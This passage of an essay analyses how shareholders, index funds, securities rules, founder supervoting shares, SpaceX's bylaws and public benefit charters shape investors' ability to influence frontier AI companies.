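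| Alphabet, June 2026 | The same climate report | 7.3% | 22.6% | Said it already disclosed enough |
| Meta, May 2026 | The same climate report | 6.9% | 22.3% | Said it already disclosed enough |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | A report on the use of data in AI | 12.2% | 37.6% | Said its existing oversight was comprehensive |
| Meta, May 2026 | A report on the use of data in AI | 10.2% | 32.9% | Opposed a proposal on the subject for the second year running |
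| Alphabet, June 2026 | An outside assessment of how to reduce AI misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% | Said its AI principles already reduced the risk |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Formal oversight of AI by the audit committee | 3.7% | 11.5% | Pointed to its new Risk and Compliance Committee |

All of these proposals failed, and none asked a company to delay or withhold a model. The founders' votes distorted the results of the climate proposals. Total support was more than twice as high at Amazon as at Alphabet or Meta, but excluding insiders' votes, it was slightly higher at Alphabet and Meta. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that all three companies gave similar replies.

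Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, which sells voting advice to investors. Much of the 2026 fall seems to come from less popular new proposals. Support for the data proposal barely changed at Alphabet or Meta between 2025 and 2026, and support for the climate proposal at Amazon fell only from 20.1% to 18.4%. But one 2026 proposal at Amazon, for an AI advisory council focused on workers, received 0.001%.

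Among Microsoft's shareholders, support for a report on AI data fell from about 36% to 13.4% in a year, and Microsoft (2025) reported 0.69% support for a proposal about censorship in generative AI. The fall in support for the data report may be a poor guide to shareholders' views on AI, since many institutions follow a proxy adviser, a firm that recommends how to vote. Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026) found that support for proposals differed sharply depending on the recommendation of the largest adviser, ISS.

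Even the human rights proposal at Microsoft, one of the best supported, deserves little of the credit for the company's decision to cut off some services to an Israeli military unit. Microsoft did this in September 2025, more than two months before the vote. The Guardian had revealed how the unit used Microsoft's cloud, and employees had protested. Shareholders may have added to the pressure, but the journalists and employees probably mattered more. This year, 56 shareholders with over $300 million of stock have sponsored a new version, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). The previous year's sponsors held $80 million.

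### How index funds vote

The largest index-fund managers have almost stopped supporting environmental and social proposals, the category that includes most requests about AI. BlackRock supported 47% of them in the year to June 2021 but less than 2% in the year to June 2025. Vanguard supported none of the about 400 US proposals in 2024. Both said many proposals were too prescriptive or did little for long-term returns. They also faced growing political pressure and had little incentive to spend money deciding which proposals were worthwhile.

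Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street could decide the outcome of votes at Microsoft, because they own about a fifth of the company and many other shareholders don't vote. If all three opposed the 2025 human rights proposal, as their records suggest, their support would have raised the vote for it from 26% to about 55%. They could not have carried any of the proposals at Alphabet, even if every other shareholder without supervoting shares had voted yes, because the supervoting shares had 58.9% of the votes.

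Pass-through voting lets a fund manager's clients decide how to vote the shares they own through the fund. BlackRock began offering it to large institutions in 2022 and has since extended it to some individual investors. Vanguard and State Street also offer it to some individuals. Individuals generally choose from a short list of voting policies, such as following the recommendations of the company's board or a proxy adviser's sustainability guidelines, rather than voting on each proposal. If they don't choose one, the manager votes for them.

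Only about 2% of the investors eligible for Vanguard's 2025 pilot chose a voting policy. If clients with 2% of the three managers' Microsoft shares chose one that favoured the human rights proposal, they would add about half a percentage point to its support. Pension funds could have a much larger effect, since one decision can redirect millions of shares. But pass-through voting can weaken fund managers' influence, because a manager that controls 8% of a company's votes has more power over the board than thousands of clients whose votes partly cancel out.

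### Who may submit a proposal

The SEC used to settle most disputes about whether a company could exclude a proposal. Its staff stopped doing this in most cases in November 2025 and in the rest on 14 August 2026, according to Debevoise's *SEC Ends Rule 14a-8 No-Action Review Process* (2026). Companies must still tell the SEC and the sponsor if they plan to exclude a proposal, and the sponsor can still sue.

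Amazon's experience suggests that SEC staff decisions had mattered. In 2025, Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals. The staff agreed that it could leave out five, sponsors withdrew three, and four went to a vote. In 2026, without the SEC's review, Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none reached the ballot. Across the market, shareholders submitted about 789 proposals in 2026, down from 951 in 2025.

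On 16 September 2026, the SEC proposed abolishing Rule 14a-8 and leaving shareholder proposals to state law and companies' own rules. In *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026), the SEC argues that it never had the legal authority for the rule, and that the rule has kept states and companies from developing alternatives. The SEC also proposed letting companies vote more of the proxies they collect on proposals that aren't in their proxy materials, though shareholders could opt out for their own shares.

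Ceres, a nonprofit that works with investors on sustainability, opposes the change and says the rule prompts useful conversations between companies and shareholders. James McRitchie, whose lawsuit against Meta's directors failed in 2024, is campaigning for Congress to oppose the change too (McRitchie, *Lobby Day*, 2026). *SEC shareholder proposal changes* (Webb and Gambetta, 2026) reports that lawsuits could delay the change and that some investors fear states will compete to offer companies the weakest rules.

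Since September 2025, Texas has let listed companies based in the state adopt a much stricter rule for shareholder proposals. They can require a proposal's sponsor to hold $1 million of the company's voting stock, or 3% of the total, for at least six months, and to solicit votes from holders of 67% of the voting power at her own expense. SpaceX, which has its headquarters in Texas, is eligible to use the law. The Texas thresholds will matter more if the SEC abolishes Rule 14a-8, because shareholders could then no longer rely on the lower federal ones.

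The existing federal rule already works badly at founder-controlled companies. A company can exclude a proposal for up to three years if shareholders have voted on the subject twice in the past five years and gave it less than 15% the last time. After three or more votes, the threshold is 25%. Founders' votes count towards the total, so at Alphabet's 2026 turnout a proposal would need about 46% of non-founder votes to reach 15% and about 77% to reach 25%. The data proposal received at most 37.6% of non-founder votes, but its official result was 12.2%, so Alphabet could exclude it next year.

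### Asking who can stop a model

A few large funds could also ask every frontier AI company who inside it has the power to stop a model's training or release. Rosenbacke and colleagues want investors to ask this, publish which companies have answered, and vote accordingly. They say a proper answer must name a person, give the date the arrangement began, include a figure that outsiders can measure (such as how many decisions changed after a challenge), and provide evidence that this power has been used or tested. A company that has never stopped a model's training or release could say so.

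The idea suits diversified investors because they don't need to understand a model to see whether a company has left out the name. Answering would reveal very little to competitors and wouldn't require any company to slow down. If Microsoft refused to answer, the three largest index managers could vote against its directors, who would have a real chance of losing. Founder-controlled companies would face only embarrassment, although customers and regulators could use the answers too. Three of the paper's four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, so they have an interest in the idea being adopted.

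American securities law makes it harder for the funds to act on what they learn. An investor with more than 5% of a company can file a short disclosure form if it isn't trying to influence control. In February 2025, SEC staff said that an investor may lose this right if it pressures management, for example by making its support for directors depend on a change in policy. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly suspended their meetings with companies in response. A fund should still be able to ask who can stop a model, but it might lose the right to use the short form if it threatens to vote against the board over the answer. Funds that agree to act together can also count as a single holder under these rules, so a group of small holders could pass 5%.

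Antitrust law is a smaller obstacle, because asking a company who has the authority to stop a model isn't asking it to produce less. Even so, the states' lawsuit over coal will probably make the asset managers' lawyers cautious.

The funds could avoid much of the legal risk by asking separately and publishing their votes. Norway's sovereign wealth fund already announces how it will vote five days before each meeting, and said in advance that it would support the 2025 human rights proposal at Microsoft. But the companies could give polished answers that change nothing, as Rosenbacke and colleagues expect many to. A named person has little power to stop a profitable release if she would lose her job for doing so.

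### What selling does to a company

When a shareholder sells her shares to another investor, the buyer pays her and the company's cash doesn't change. If she sells for ethical reasons and the buyer doesn't share them, the company is left with one fewer shareholder who has those concerns.

Selling affects the company only through the share price. If many people refuse to own a company's shares, the remaining investors have to hold more of them than they would like, which concentrates their risk. They will do so only if the price falls enough to raise their expected return. That return is the company's cost of equity, and if it rises, the company gets less money for each new share it sells and fewer of its projects are worth financing.

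Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen estimated the size of this effect in *The Impact of Impact Investing*. In a standard model like theirs, the increase in the cost of capital is

Δr = M · v · w · (1 − ρ²) · q / (1 − q).

Here M is the extra return that investors demand for owning stocks, and v is the variance of the company's returns divided by the variance of the market's returns. The company makes up a fraction w of the market, its returns have a correlation of ρ with those of other companies, and investors with a fraction q of all wealth refuse to own it. If ρ is close to 1, the effect is tiny because other investors can easily sell similar shares to make room for this company's.

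If an AI company makes up 2% of the market and its shares are twice as volatile as the market, v is 4. With M at 5% and ρ at 0.5, the company's cost of capital rises by about 0.03 percentage points when 10% of investors' money avoids it. This lowers its share price by about 1% if its payouts are expected to grow forever at a rate 3 percentage points below its original cost of capital. If half of all investors' money avoided the company, its cost of capital would rise by 0.3 percentage points and its share price would fall by about 9%.

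Berk and van Binsbergen estimated that existing ethical investment changes the cost of capital by less than 0.005 percentage points. They calculated that ethical investors would need more than 80% of all investable wealth to raise it by one percentage point. They concluded that these investors should buy shares and vote them.

Several economists have found larger effects. Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen estimated that moving $1 from bonds into stocks raises the value of the whole stock market by about $5, because most investors are slow to trade against such flows. Standard models predict a far smaller effect. Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk found in *The Price of Sin* (2009) that tobacco, alcohol and gambling shares had returned 2.5% to 3% more a year than comparable shares, as expected if many investors avoided them. Later researchers attributed much of that gap to the companies' high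 profitability. Niels Gormsen, Kilian Huber and Sangmin Oh reported in *Climate Capitalists* (2023) that executives at greener companies had come to believe their cost of capital was about one percentage point lower than that of more polluting companies. If executives act on that belief, selling could influence them even where its true effect on the cost of capital is small.

A higher cost of capital can also make a company behave worse. Samuel Hartzmark and Kelly Shue found in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* (2022) that heavily polluting companies became more polluting when their cost of capital rose, while cheaper capital hardly changed companies that were already clean. An AI developer short of money might likewise cut safety testing before the products that bring in revenue.

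Refusing to buy new shares has a more direct effect, especially when a company relies on a few large investors. OpenAI lowered its target valuation this autumn after too few investors wanted to join its funding round. Those who declined may have thought the price was too high, but a group that objected to a company's safety record could have the same effect. A small investor's refusal has little effect, since someone who declined ten shares in Anthropic's IPO withheld $830 from an $81.3 billion sale, and another buyer would gladly have bought them.

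### When voting works better than selling

The economists Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales compared voting and selling in *Exit versus Voice* (2022). In their model, companies can pay to stop harming others, and some investors care at least a little about other people. If most investors are like this and own small stakes in many companies, voting leads to the best result for society, but selling does not.

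A small shareholder's vote costs her almost nothing, even if her side wins. Suppose a $1 trillion company is voting on a delay that would cost it $10 billion and spare other people $30 billion of expected harm, a net gain to society of $20 billion. A shareholder with $10,000 of stock would lose $100. If her vote decides the outcome, she should vote for the delay as long as she values a dollar for society at least one two-hundred-millionth as much as a dollar of her own. A founder who owns 13% of the company would lose $1.3 billion, so to vote for the delay he would have to value a dollar for society at least about a fifteenth as much as his own.

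If the small shareholder sells, she gives up an investment she would otherwise like to own, and other investors buy most of what she and people like her sell. Anyone who doesn't care about the harm can profit by buying at the lower price, which undoes part of the effect of the selling. She therefore has less reason to join a boycott than to vote for the delay.

Four of the model's conditions fail at most frontier AI companies:

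- **The majority decides.** Founders can outvote everyone else at Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX and, on general matters, Anthropic.
- **The vote binds the company.** Shareholders can usually only ask for a report.
- **Voters know the cost and the harm.** The delay in the example is worthwhile only if the expected harm exceeds $10 billion, and experts disagree about such figures by factors of thousands.
- **People vote on their own values.** Fund managers vote for many small shareholders and aim at financial returns, and rational apathy keeps many of the others from voting.

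The argument for voice applies best to Microsoft, because it meets the first of these conditions. Where a founder controls the vote, the result depends on how much he cares about other people. If he cares only about money, exit works better in the model, although neither strategy generally achieves the best outcome for society. Broccardo, Hart and Zingales also count customer boycotts as exit. Customers could probably put more pressure on a company like Anthropic than shareholders could, because cancelling a subscription cuts the company's revenue immediately.

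### Whether a worried person should own the shares

Someone who fears what an AI company might do can't expect to change much by buying or selling $1,000 of its stock. In the example above, the share price fell by only 1% when investors with 10% of all wealth avoided the company. If they own the stock, they should still have a reason they would be comfortable stating.

Moral objections to owning the shares don't depend on their price. A person might refuse to profit from something she thinks is wrong, just as she might refuse to buy stolen goods even if someone else would buy them. Selling can also help a public campaign. In 2013, Atif Ansar, Ben Caldecott and James Tilbury studied the movement to sell fossil-fuel shares and concluded that its main power lay in stigmatising the industry, which could make restrictive laws more likely. A sale can add to that stigma only if it is public, as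 when a university announces one.

A shareholder who sells gives up her vote and her right to submit proposals or sue. These rights are worth keeping at Microsoft, but less so at Anthropic or SpaceX. If she keeps her shares, she can also give away any profits that trouble her. Avoiding the companies is expensive for someone who saves through index funds, since Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft make up a large part of any broad American fund. She would have to find a fund that excludes them, probably pay higher fees, and accept returns that could differ a lot from the market's.

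The best financial argument for buying shares is that they can serve as a hedge, an investment that pays off when other things go badly. A translator who expects AI to reduce her income could own AI shares, which might rise in value as her earnings fell. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran similarly argued in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2019) that a charity may do more good by investing in companies that cause the problem it fights, because it will have more money when the problem gets worse.

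Suppose a donor who funds AI safety research thinks AI is equally likely to advance slowly or quickly. Her money would grow to $20,000 in a broad fund either way, while in AI shares it would grow to $10,000 in the slow case and $30,000 in the fast case. If each dollar does twice as much good in the fast case, the AI shares are worth an average of $35,000 to her cause, measured in slow-case dollars, compared with $30,000 for the broad fund.

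The hedge pays nothing if AI kills her, and it may fail in less extreme cases. The company she chose could lose to a competitor or lose most of its value after a serious accident. Its share price could also fall if investors have already priced in rapid progress and progress is slower than they expected. She can reduce the risk of picking the wrong company by spreading her money across several developers and their suppliers, but owners of a broad fund already have much of this protection.

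Ownership could also bias an investor's judgment, since even $50 of assets changed some people's votes in the Israeli experiment. An investor who hopes her shares will double may look harder for reasons to think the company is safe. She might reduce this bias by deciding in advance what evidence would make her support strict regulation. A broad fund should bias her less than a large stake in one developer, because its value depends less on that company's success.

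It seems reasonable for a worried saver with no professional role in AI to keep a broad fund and use whatever votes it gives her. Buying extra AI shares as a hedge is also defensible if her job or her charity is exposed to AI. The case for avoiding the shares is much stronger for journalists, safety researchers and officials, whose judgments about these companies affect other people. American law already generally bars federal employees from working on a matter that would directly affect a company in which they own more than $15,000 of stock.

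## Founders who hold most of the votes

At SpaceX, Meta and Alphabet, a proposal can fail even if it wins a large majority of the votes the founders don't hold. In May 2026, a proposal to give every Meta share one vote received 26.5% support, according to Mr. CorpGov. If Zuckerberg cast all his votes against it, about 85% of the other votes were in favour.

Zuckerberg's power comes from supervoting shares, which carry more votes than an ordinary share with the same cash-flow right. At all three companies they carry ten votes each. Suppose a company has 1,000 shares and the founder owns 91 of them, all supervoting. He has 910 votes, and the holders of the other 909 shares have 909. In general, if his shares carry k votes each and everyone else's carry one, a founder with a fraction f of the shares has a majority when k·f > 1 − f, or

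f > 1 / (k + 1).

A founder whose shares carry ten votes each, while everyone else's carry one, needs just over 9% of the company to hold most of the votes. The founder needs even less if the company also issues non-voting shares. Alphabet has issued them since 2014, and they now make up about 45% of its shares.

| Company | Founders | Share of votes | Share of all stock | Smallest stake that would keep control of the board |
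| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | 82.4% | About 46%, including shares he hasn't earned yet | About 3.6% |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About 61% | About 13% | About 9% |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | 52.7% | About 6% in supervoting shares, plus non-voting stock | About 5.6% |

The last column assumes that supervoting shares become ordinary ones when the founders sell them, and that other holders keep theirs. Musk's figures come from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed nine days before the company listed. His share of the votes fell to about 82.3% when the banks running the offering used their option to buy extra shares. Zuckerberg's share of the votes at a meeting is larger than 61% because some other shareholders don't vote. In May 2026 he held about 66% of the votes present, judging by the totals Meta reported. Page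 and Brin have a majority only when they vote together.

Musk could keep control of SpaceX with less than 4% of its roughly 13.1 billion shares. The company's supervoting shares, called Class B, elect 51% of the directors on their own as long as any exist. Other people hold about 477 million Class B shares, so Musk needs only slightly more than that to outvote them. He has agreed not to sell for 366 days after the IPO, but could then sell most of his stock.

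In January 2026, SpaceX also granted Musk 1.3 billion restricted shares that he earns only if the company meets targets including a Mars colony of one million people. He can already vote them, which led the law professor Ann Lipton to say he had found a way to "hack the normal rules of corporate organization", Texas Lawbook reports. For now, the grant only raises his share of the votes from about 78% to 82%. But even if he sold every share he has already earned, the unearned ones would still let him choose most of the board.

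Only the Class B holders can remove Musk as a director, chief executive or chairman. Fortune (2026) quotes a letter from public pension funds pointing out that SpaceX can therefore fire him only if he votes for his own removal.

### The case for founder control

Page and Brin made the case for founder control in a letter to investors before Google's IPO in 2004. They wanted to be free to ignore quarterly forecasts and to fund projects with, for example, a 10% chance of earning a billion dollars. They warned that people who bought shares would have little influence over strategy. They also argued that a company that did good things for the world would serve its shareholders better in the long run, even if it gave up some short-term gains.

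Google has funded long-term AI research. It bought the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014 and supported it through years of losses, and DeepMind's researchers now build Gemini. Musk told SpaceX employees in a 2013 email that one reason for keeping the company private was his fear that they would lose sight of Mars if they worried about the share price. SpaceX's prospectus warns that its Moon and Mars projects may not earn meaningful revenue for a long time. But Microsoft, which has no controlling founder, invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, so a company doesn't need one to fund long-term AI research.

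Founder control also prevents hostile takeovers. Zuckerberg told employees in 2019 that without it, he would probably have lost his job in 2006 for refusing to sell Facebook to Yahoo for $1 billion. Twitter had one vote per share, so it lacked this protection. Its board at first resisted Musk's bid in 2022 but soon accepted $44 billion, and Musk then dismissed much of the staff who had moderated its content. A cautious AI company whose share price had fallen could attract a buyer who wanted to drop its safeguards, although few buyers could afford a company worth $1 trillion.

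The most important claim for AI safety is that a founder with most of the votes can choose lower profits. In November 2017, Zuckerberg told investors that spending on security would significantly reduce Facebook's profits and that protecting its users mattered more. The following July, Facebook's shares fell 19% in a day after the company forecast slower growth and higher costs. A chief executive without voting control might have had to reverse course or resign, but Zuckerberg's position was never in danger.

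### The case against it

If Zuckerberg spends $10 billion of Meta's money on a project that fails, his own shares lose about $1.3 billion, and other shareholders bear the rest. Most chief executives own even less of their companies, but their shareholders can replace them. A founder can also lose interest, become ill or get worse at the job while keeping control. That control may even outlive him. SpaceX's Class B shares, for example, keep their ten votes when Musk transfers them to relatives or certain trusts.

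Money may not explain much of what such a founder does. At the IPO price of $135 a share, the shares Musk had already earned were worth about $640 billion. Another 20% would hardly change what he could buy. Reaching Mars, beating his rivals or deciding how people use AI might matter much more to him, and he could pursue any of these even if doing so reduced both profit and safety.

Musk once saw a reason to limit his own voting power. Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk's interplanetary manifesto* mentions his complaint about having too little say at Tesla, his electric-car company. In January 2024, he wrote that he wanted about 25% of Tesla's votes before making it a leader in AI and robotics. He said this would give him influence but still let others overrule him. At SpaceX, he holds more than three times that share of the votes.

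Founders with secure control have used it in very different ways. In 2010, Brin was a leading supporter of Google's decision to stop censoring its search results in China, and the company lost business there as a result. In February 2025, he told staff working on Gemini that the final race to human-level AI had begun, recommended a 60-hour week and complained that the company was building "nanny products" with too many filters. Zuckerberg, who had accepted lower profits for security, rejected a proposal in 2020 to ban Instagram filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, according to court documents unsealed in 2023. Musk incorporated xAI in March 2023 and later that month signed a public letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

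Founder control makes a company's safety depend on one or two people's judgment, whether investors are pressing for speed or caution. If the founders at each of three companies had an independent 80% chance of being careful, the chance that all three were careful would be only 51%. A careful founder also can't prevent a disaster at a competitor. Ordinary boards may do no better, since the same investors could push all of them towards speed. But if a serious mistake is survivable, shareholders can at least replace an ordinary board afterwards.

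### Whether investors could restrain Meta's spending

Investors have reacted both badly and well to Meta's AI spending plans, so the company is not a clear case of a founder overriding investors. Its shares fell about 11% in a day in October 2025, after it said that its costs would grow much faster in 2026, largely because of AI. In January 2026, it forecast capital spending of $115 billion to $135 billion for the year, up from about $72 billion in 2025, but its shares rose because its advertising business was doing so well.

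Meta (2026) reported that in the first quarter, costs rose 35% from a year earlier, revenue rose 33% and operating profit rose about 30%. Zuckerberg said the company was on track to deliver "personal superintelligence to billions of people". Shareholders never had a binding vote on the spending. Many probably supported it, but they could not have stopped him if they had opposed it.

An earlier dispute, over the metaverse, is a better test. In October 2022, after Meta's shares had lost more than half their value in a year, the investor Brad Gerstner published a letter asking the company to cut its staff costs by at least 20%, reduce its capital spending and limit its metaverse investment to $5 billion a year. Meta announced 11,000 job cuts within weeks and another 10,000 in March 2023. But its virtual-reality division lost $16 billion in 2023 and nearly $18 billion in 2024.

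Investors may therefore have had some influence without votes, probably because a low share price makes it harder to pay employees in stock. They got many of the savings they wanted but could not make Zuckerberg give up the project he cared about most. A fall in the share price would probably not stop a founder who felt as strongly about building superintelligence.

### Evidence on dual-class companies

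Companies with more than one class of stock are usually called dual-class, even when they have three or more classes. In 2025, 41% of American IPOs were dual-class, up from about 10% over the previous 45 years, according to data from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites.

*The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), by law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel, accepts that founder control may be useful at first but argues that it should not last forever. The best person to run a company at its IPO may be a poor choice twenty years later. Founders also tend to sell shares over time, so they bear less of the cost of their mistakes. The founders of Snap, the maker of Snapchat, were in their twenties when it listed in 2017 and could keep control for fifty years.

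Bebchuk and Kastiel also explain why founders may keep control even when it harms the company. Suppose giving up control would make a $1 trillion company worth 10% more. Shareholders together would gain $100 billion, but a founder with 5% of the stock would gain only $5 billion. He would refuse if control was worth more than $5 billion to him. Bebchuk and Kastiel propose that extra votes expire after a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless the other shareholders vote to extend them.

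Several American studies support this concern about age:

- Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste compared dual-class and similar single-class companies from 1980 to 2015 in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (2018). The dual-class companies had higher valuations when they listed, but that advantage had disappeared roughly six to nine years later.
- Robert Jackson, then an SEC commissioner, reported in 2018 on 157 dual-class IPOs from the previous fifteen years. Seven or more years after listing, companies whose founders could keep control forever had much lower valuations than those whose extra votes would expire.
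- Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick studied dual-class companies from 1995 to 2002 in *Extreme Governance* (2010). Companies tended to be worth more when insiders had more of the cash-flow rights, and less when they had more of the votes.

Dual-class technology companies often do well at first. Ritter found that dual-class technology companies that have gone public since 1980 outperformed similar stocks by roughly 19 percentage points in the three years after listing, while those with a single class of stock underperformed by 2.4 points. The voting structure may not have caused the good returns, because founders with the most promising companies can most easily persuade investors to accept shares with few votes. Averages are also a weak guide to any one company. Alphabet and Meta, listed for 22 and 14 years, are well past the age at which the average advantage disappeared, yet they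 are among the most valuable companies in the world.

None of these studies can show whether founder control makes a catastrophe more likely. They measure value to shareholders, which omits most harm to other people. If a founder refused the imaginary release described earlier, which was good for shareholders but bad for society, the refusal would lower the company's expected value and count as evidence against founder control. Catastrophes are also too rare to compare how often they happen with and without founder control. Even a combined 3,000 years of history across many companies without a catastrophe would be compatible with a risk of 0.1% per company per year.

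### SpaceX's limits on lawsuits

SpaceX's shareholders can't outvote Musk, and its bylaws also make it hard to sue him, the company or its other directors. The prospectus sets out where a shareholder must take almost any dispute, including one under federal securities law:

1. She must start in the Texas Business Court, a specialised state court that opened in 2024.
2. If another court issues a final judgment refusing to send the case there, it goes to binding arbitration in Houston, where private arbitrators decide it.
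3. If a court won't enforce the arbitration rule, the case goes to the federal court in Houston, or to the local state courts if the federal court lacks jurisdiction.

At every stage, the bylaws rule out juries and class actions, in which one lawsuit covers many people with the same complaint. Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX Becomes the First Major IPO Issuer to Implement the SEC's New* (2026) suggests that the ban on class actions could matter more than arbitration. If SpaceX's shares lost half their IPO price because the company had lied about xAI's safety, someone who bought ten shares would lose $675, far less than a lawsuit would cost. Buyers of all 556 million shares in the main offering would lose $37.5 billion, easily enough to justify a lawsuit, but they could not sue together. SpaceX itself warns that a small claim could cost more to bring than the shareholder might recover.

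SpaceX's bylaws make arbitration a fallback for shareholder claims, although many news reports said that all such claims would go to arbitration. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* argues that the fallback is deliberate. Federal law reserves the most important securities-fraud claims for federal courts, so the Texas Business Court, a state court, may be unable to hear them, in which case they would go to arbitration. SpaceX maintains that the Business Court can hear these claims but admits that no court has tested its position.

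The bylaws also restrict derivative suits, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf, usually over misconduct by its directors. A derivative suit led Alphabet to create the Risk and Compliance Committee mentioned in the previous section. At SpaceX, only a holder or group with 3% of the shares can bring one, a stake worth about $53 billion at the IPO price. Only Musk and Antonio Gracias, a SpaceX director whose investment firm held nearly 4%, met that threshold alone among the people in the prospectus's ownership table. Texas law also requires proof of fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing violation of law, so carelessness about a dangerous AI model would not be enough.

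SpaceX has also adopted the strict Texas rule on shareholder proposals. One part of its prospectus says that sponsors must hold 3% of the voting shares, worth $53 billion, while another also mentions the law's alternative threshold of $1 million. A small group of pension funds could submit a proposal under the $1 million threshold but not under the 3% one.

### Objections and court tests

SpaceX says it adopted these rules to make the application of Texas law more consistent. Supporters of such rules also say they reduce the cost of class actions, which current shareholders partly bear. The SEC used to block companies from going public if they required shareholders to arbitrate disputes. It changed its policy in September 2025, reasoning that federal law generally requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements. Delaware has since barred its companies from forcing internal disputes into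 arbitration, so Anthropic could not copy that part of SpaceX's bylaws.

Three days before SpaceX listed, the Council of Institutional Investors, whose members manage about $5.2 trillion, and officials from several large public pension funds asked the company to reconsider its governance provisions. *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026) requested one vote per share or, failing that, an end to the extra votes within seven years. It also requested a mostly independent board and normal access to the courts.

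The association also raised a problem with SpaceX's decision to let some insiders sell soon after its second-quarter results, instead of making them all wait the usual 180 days. Investors have especially strong rights to sue over a false prospectus, but only if they can show that their shares came from the offering it described. Once insiders' older shares start trading, later buyers usually can't tell whether theirs came from the offering. Letting some insiders sell early therefore shortened the period in which buyers could be confident of having those rights.

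*‘Novel and extreme’* (Grice, 2026) reports that a Danish pension fund, AkademikerPension, refused to buy SpaceX shares because of their price and what the fund called a "catastrophic governance structure". SpaceX kept the governance provisions and still raised $75 billion. Investors who dislike founder control will often accept it if they expect the shares to rise.

Courts have so far upheld similar rules at other companies. In March 2026, a federal judge in Texas dismissed a derivative suit by a small shareholder of Southwest Airlines, which had also adopted a 3% threshold, according to DLA Piper's *Federal court upholds law allowing Texas companies to set minimum ownership requirement* (2026). The shareholder had argued that the board breached its duty by adopting the threshold. Mondaq's *Federal Court Upholds Texas's Stock Ownership Threshold for Shareholder Derivative Claims* explains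 that the judge treated this as another derivative claim, which the shareholder owned too little stock to bring.

In April, a Delaware judge dismissed three suits about Musk's conduct at Tesla because the company's rules required shareholders to bring such suits in Texas. She stressed that Tesla's shareholders had voted for that requirement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Beats Lawsuits Filed in Delaware Just Before Texas Move* (2026). SpaceX's public shareholders never voted on its rules, which treat buying a share as consent to them.

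No court appears to have ruled on SpaceX's arbitration clause or its ban on class actions. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits’ Orbit So Easily* (2026) expect a challenge. They also warn that the company could face an impractical number of separate arbitrations, although the bylaws are meant to prevent this by pausing similar claims until the first one ends.

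A merger with Tesla could be the first major test. In October, SpaceX confirmed that a board committee was considering one, days after Musk called it a good idea, according to Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger*. Musk runs both companies but owns a much larger fraction of SpaceX, so he would profit from terms that favoured SpaceX over Tesla. He might also accept a worse price for SpaceX to control a larger company. A SpaceX shareholder who thought the price unfair would have to sue individually in the Texas Business Court. If the claim belonged to the company, she would first need allies with about 3% of its shares.

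## Trusts, foundations and public benefit charters

Musk, Zuckerberg and Alphabet's founders can decide on their own to make their companies more or less careful, and shareholders can't stop them. Anthropic and OpenAI limit their leaders in two ways. Both are public benefit corporations, so their directors must consider the interests of people who own no shares. At each company, a body with a public mission also chooses most or all of the directors.

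### What the charter requires of directors

Delaware has allowed companies to become public benefit corporations (PBCs) since 2013. The law doesn't specify how much weight a PBC's directors must give to shareholders' financial interests, the people the company affects, and its stated public purpose. Directors meet their duty to balance the three if they inform themselves, have no personal conflict of interest, and make a decision that at least one person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. Owning the company's stock isn't by itself a conflict, so a director who holds billions of dollars of it may still decide how much profit to give up.

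The hypothetical release described earlier would earn shareholders $39.5 billion on average and cost society $150.5 billion. A PBC's directors could refuse it and say openly that they were protecting the public. Directors of an ordinary corporation could refuse too, but they would be wise to give a reason that concerned shareholders, such as the risk of lawsuits. If the PBC's directors had studied the evidence and believed that the model's medical benefits, say, justified the danger, they could also approve the release, and a court would not redo their calculation.

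The difference between a public benefit corporation (PBC) and an ordinary corporation matters more when the company is for sale. Once directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation decide to sell it for cash, they must seek the best price available, under *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes* (1986). Elon Musk offered $54.20 a share for Twitter in 2022. If another buyer had offered $50 and promised to keep Twitter's content moderators, the board could hardly have preferred that bid. A PBC's board could have chosen either bid, but its shareholders could have voted out directors who gave up $4.20 a share.

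The law professor Stavros Gadinis writes in *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026) that the corporate form "confers discretion without directing its exercise". Directors who have such discretion might not use it. For *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (2021), Lucian Bebchuk, Kobi Kastiel and Roberto Tallarita studied more than 100 sales of companies to private equity firms in which state laws allowed directors to consider employees, customers and local communities when negotiating. The directors won higher prices for shareholders and often benefits for executives, but very little protection for anyone else.

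Directors of any Delaware corporation must make a good-faith effort to monitor the risks most central to its business. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no system for monitoring food safety. Gadinis argues that verdicts over harmful products could bring AI safety under this rule. He cites a March 2026 verdict in which a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive designs that had harmed a teenager. But a board can meet this duty by monitoring a danger closely, even if it then decides to accept the danger.

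### Who can enforce the balance

Only shareholders can sue a PBC's directors for failing to balance the three interests, even though the directors must also consider the people the company harms. The shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the company's stock or, if it is listed, either 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

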